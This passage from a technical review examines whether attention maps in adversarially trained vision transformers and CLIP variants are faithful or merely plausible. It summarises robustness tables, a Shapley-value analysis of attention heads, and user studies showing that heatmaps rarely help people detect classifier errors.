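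The altered images are faithful in a narrow sense, since the added features raise the class's score in that network. But they don't show which parts of the original image the prediction depended on. The additions' resemblance to legs or a hole makes the explanation more plausible, but not more faithful. The altered regions also often did not match the network's Grad-CAM heatmap. Woods and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Grad-CAM's linear approximation of the network. Making the network robust did not make the two explanations agree, whichever is better.

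### Attention maps that people can read

There is less evidence about attention weights. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared an ordinary DeiT-S with one adversarially trained at a budget of 4/255. They drew the classification token's weights for each of the six heads in the last block. In the ordinary network, most maps were sparse and resembled each other. In the adversarially trained one, different heads picked out different parts of the image. (This is unlike the simplified transformer that Zhang, Ding and colleagues analysed, in which adversarial training left the weights nearly uniform.)

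Croce and Hein call the new maps "significantly more interpretable", but they judged them by eye from a few examples, so the result is about plausibility. A deletion test on both networks, with random deletion orders as a baseline, would show whether the maps had also become more faithful.

They did measure robustness, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and networks adversarially trained at 4/255:

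| Network | Self-attention | Clean accuracy | Changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value | Changes of Euclidean length up to 2 | One 16 × 16 patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | Yes | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | Yes, across channels | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, modified | No | 69.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% | 17.1% |
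| ConvNeXt-T | No | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% | 21.9% |

The two networks that did best under the attack used in training have no attention layer. The transformers do better under attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the changes to the image, which were not used in training. But in shorter training runs, ResNet-50's accuracy under such an attack rose from 16.7% to 35.4% when Croce and Hein changed only its first layer, making it cut the image into patches. Much of the transformers' advantage may therefore come from the patches.

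Their patch attack, which searches over many positions, left DeiT-S with 0.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 1.2% when the networks had no adversarial training. Fu and colleagues had reported 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50 on other photographs. The large gap between the two networks in their results seems to have come partly from a weaker attack.

Readable gradients also don't guarantee readable attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes vision transformers trained to agree with maps of the image regions that people find important. The training changed the gradient maps a lot, but attention rollout had a correlation of 0.38 with the human maps after training and 0.393 without it. The training apparently changed how the network used visual information without changing where it attended. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends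 treating attention maps as qualitative, because they may not faithfully represent a token's importance across networks and training settings.

None of these studies ran the experiment needed to show that attention itself improves both robustness and interpretability. Researchers would need four versions of one network: with and without the attention layer, each trained with and without adversarial training. They would run AutoAttack on all four and test the same kind of heatmap on each, along with the attention map in the versions that have one.

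### Heads that make a network robust by looking at nothing

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that contradicts the idea that robust attention concentrates on the object. The study compared ordinary CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions of the classes, with two adversarially fine-tuned versions, FARE and TeCoA.

To find which parts of FARE made it robust, they replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting at the input. They tested each combination on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, under AutoAttack at 4/255. Ordinary CLIP had 0% accuracy. Replacing the embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

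In that first attention layer, ordinary CLIP's classification token attended to the outlines and textures of objects. FARE's attended to white regions, often in the background. Nie and colleagues then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, to find out which heads the robustness came from. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance on attacked images when only the heads in the set $S$ are working. With $H$ heads in total, the credit of head $h$ is

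$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \not\ni h} \frac{|S|!\,(H-|S|-1)!}{H!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A head's credit is the average improvement in robust accuracy from switching it on, over all possible orders of switching on the heads. Suppose there are two heads, and robust accuracy is 10% with neither, 40% with head A alone, 20% with head B alone and 60% with both. Head A adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its credit is 35. Head B's credit is 15, and the two credits add up to the total gain of 50 points. Switching off one head at a time would have credited A with 40 points and B with 20, for a sum of 60, which is more than the total gain.

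The heads with the highest credit concentrated their attention on plain white regions. A few heads had negative credit, and their attention was more diffuse and closer to the objects. The credits appear only in a chart. Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that ignoring the objects' texture makes the network robust. The method tests what each head contributes, but not whether it contributes because it attends to white regions. The credits also depend on what replaces a head that is switched off, and the paper doesn't specify the replacement.

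They also measured how much the first attention layer's output depends on the image, using the average cosine similarity between outputs:

| Network | Two different photographs | A photograph and a plain white image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.37 | 0.374 |
| TeCoA | 0.98 | 0.898 |
| FARE | 0.985 | 0.948 |

A layer can have a similarity of 0.98 and still respond to the image. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although their second entries are opposite, and later layers could use that difference.

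In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues took ordinary CLIP, filtered fine detail out of the image, and replaced the first attention layer's output with FARE's response to a white image, multiplied by 1.2, so that the layer's output was the same for every input. Averaged over 16 datasets, clean accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 53.8%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary CLIP. A map of that layer's attention weights could not explain these predictions, because the weights no longer affected them.

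The robust accuracies are probably too high. FARE's accuracy is only 3.4 points lower under the strongest attack at 4/255 than on clean images, whereas Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-S fell from 66.5% to 35.5% at the same budget. Ordinary PGD also lowered the accuracy of the network with the fixed output more than AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, which left it at 55.6%. A stronger attack might lower all these figures and change the ranking of the heads.

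The result is compatible with Croce and Hein's maps, which come from the last block, because one network could have readable weights in its last layer and apparently meaningless ones in its first. Rollout multiplies the layers together, so if every token in the first layer attended only to white background, at least half of the weight in the final heatmap would fall there. The heatmap would look wrong even if it described the first layer correctly.

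### Changed attention with similar features

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside ViT-B when it becomes more robust. They use "adversarial" to mean training on images with Gaussian blur or noise, so the study concerns common corruptions, not deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned the network on 10,000 altered photographs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

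Training on blur didn't help with noise, and training on noise didn't help with blur. If the network had learned to rely more on the object itself, we would expect either kind of training to give at least some benefit for both. It seems more likely that the network learned to cope with the particular corruption it was trained on.

To measure how widely attention spreads, Gao and colleagues used entropy:

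$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 if one token gets all the weight and about 5.3 if 197 tokens share it equally. Fine-tuning on blur changed the difference in entropy between clean and blurred images, while fine-tuning on noise had less effect in the later layers. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the change. It concludes that fine-tuning may help the network focus on specific patches, but it also describes the original network's attention on blurred images as more concentrated than the fine-tuned network's.

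They then trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal vectors using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. For each patch, they measured how similar the active features in the clean image were to those in the blurred one. These similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned networks.

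Gao and colleagues conclude that the features did not change fundamentally. But their comparison shows only that blur disturbs the features about as much after fine-tuning as before, and the two networks could have different features that are equally sensitive to blur. The analysis also gives no support for the idea that the network learned to detect different features, which someone might infer from the change in attention alone.

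### Steady maps and steady predictions

An attention map can stay the same while the prediction changes, because the map leaves out the values that the weights multiply. Suppose "wonderful" replaces "dreadful" in the review "dreadful slow film", with the same attention score but a value of 3 instead of −3. The weights are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but the output changes from −2.24 to 1.75.

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues studied a transformer that answers questions about images by choosing from 3,129 answers. They compared its attention maps with records of where people look to answer the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Asked what kind of truck was in a picture, the network attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when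 it was a dump truck. Whether this network attended to the right place was therefore almost unrelated to whether its answer was right, although the averages compare different questions rather than one image before and after an attack.

Heatmaps can also change while the prediction stays the same. In Wu and colleagues' attacks on InceptionV3, the overlap between the brightest cells of the clean and attacked heatmaps was only 0.677 when the attack failed. A method that stabilizes attention weights, such as Attention AT, therefore needs separate tests of its predictions on perturbed inputs and of whether its maps are faithful.

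### Whether maps help people catch errors

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it helped people notice when a classifier is wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people and a network that identifies bird species. Of nine groups of participants, one saw only images and predictions, and the other eight also saw one kind of explanation each. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

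People did not do significantly better with any of five kinds of heatmap than with no explanation. They did better with two other methods, one based on concepts such as stripes and one that shows what would have to change for a different prediction. People rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three methods without heatmaps between 6.1 and 7.4.

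The title of Akula and Zhu's paper is stronger than its evidence supports. They tested VGG-16, which has no attention layer, and their "attention" maps were saliency maps from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. They also give no figures for the main comparison. With about 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

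Other studies did use attention layers. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked 280 people to predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about images. Without any help, people correctly predicted whether the network would be right 62.66% of the time, while always guessing "right" would have scored 58.29%. Showing them the attention maps made no significant difference. Feedback on 50 earlier examples raised their accuracy by 13.09 points. It also raised their accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the task themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

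In the study by Ray and colleagues, people's predictions of whether the network was right were correct 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them. People tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, which it did just as often for wrong answers. Ray and colleagues also trained a map to resemble human attention. Its correlation with human attention rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so making a map more plausible can make a network's errors look more convincing.

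They had more success with an "error map", which highlights regions where the network is likely to fail. Together with a better choice of attention map, it raised people's accuracy to 60.00%. People recognised more of the wrong answers (60.42% instead of 49.31%) but fewer of the right ones (59.53% instead of 64.02%), so part of the effect came from people becoming more suspicious in general.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used a classifier whose highlights have a better claim to be faithful. One recurrent network selects words with hard attention, and a second sees only those words when it predicts how toxic a comment is. The participants had to estimate what share of readers would find a comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Carton and colleagues deliberately included many comments that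 the classifier had got wrong. These are the results for four groups of 80 people:

| What people saw with the comment | Correct | Estimate too low | Estimate too high | Seconds per comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

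Adding highlights to the prediction saved about two seconds per comment but left accuracy unchanged. Highlights alone made people underestimate toxicity more often, perhaps because this classifier tends to highlight nothing in comments it classifies as harmless. Carton and colleagues chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a large benefit is unlikely.

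Heatmaps help in some settings. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of these 47, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm, with many studies reporting more than one of these results. Maps usually helped people judge the network only where its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them classify the image themselves only where the prediction was right. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

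A team that wants reviewers to catch a classifier's errors should therefore test the maps on the reviewers' own task. The test should include a group that sees no maps, and enough wrong predictions to measure how many the reviewers catch. A third group should get feedback on the classifier's past predictions instead of maps, since this worked much better than attention maps in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study and requires no access to the network's weights.
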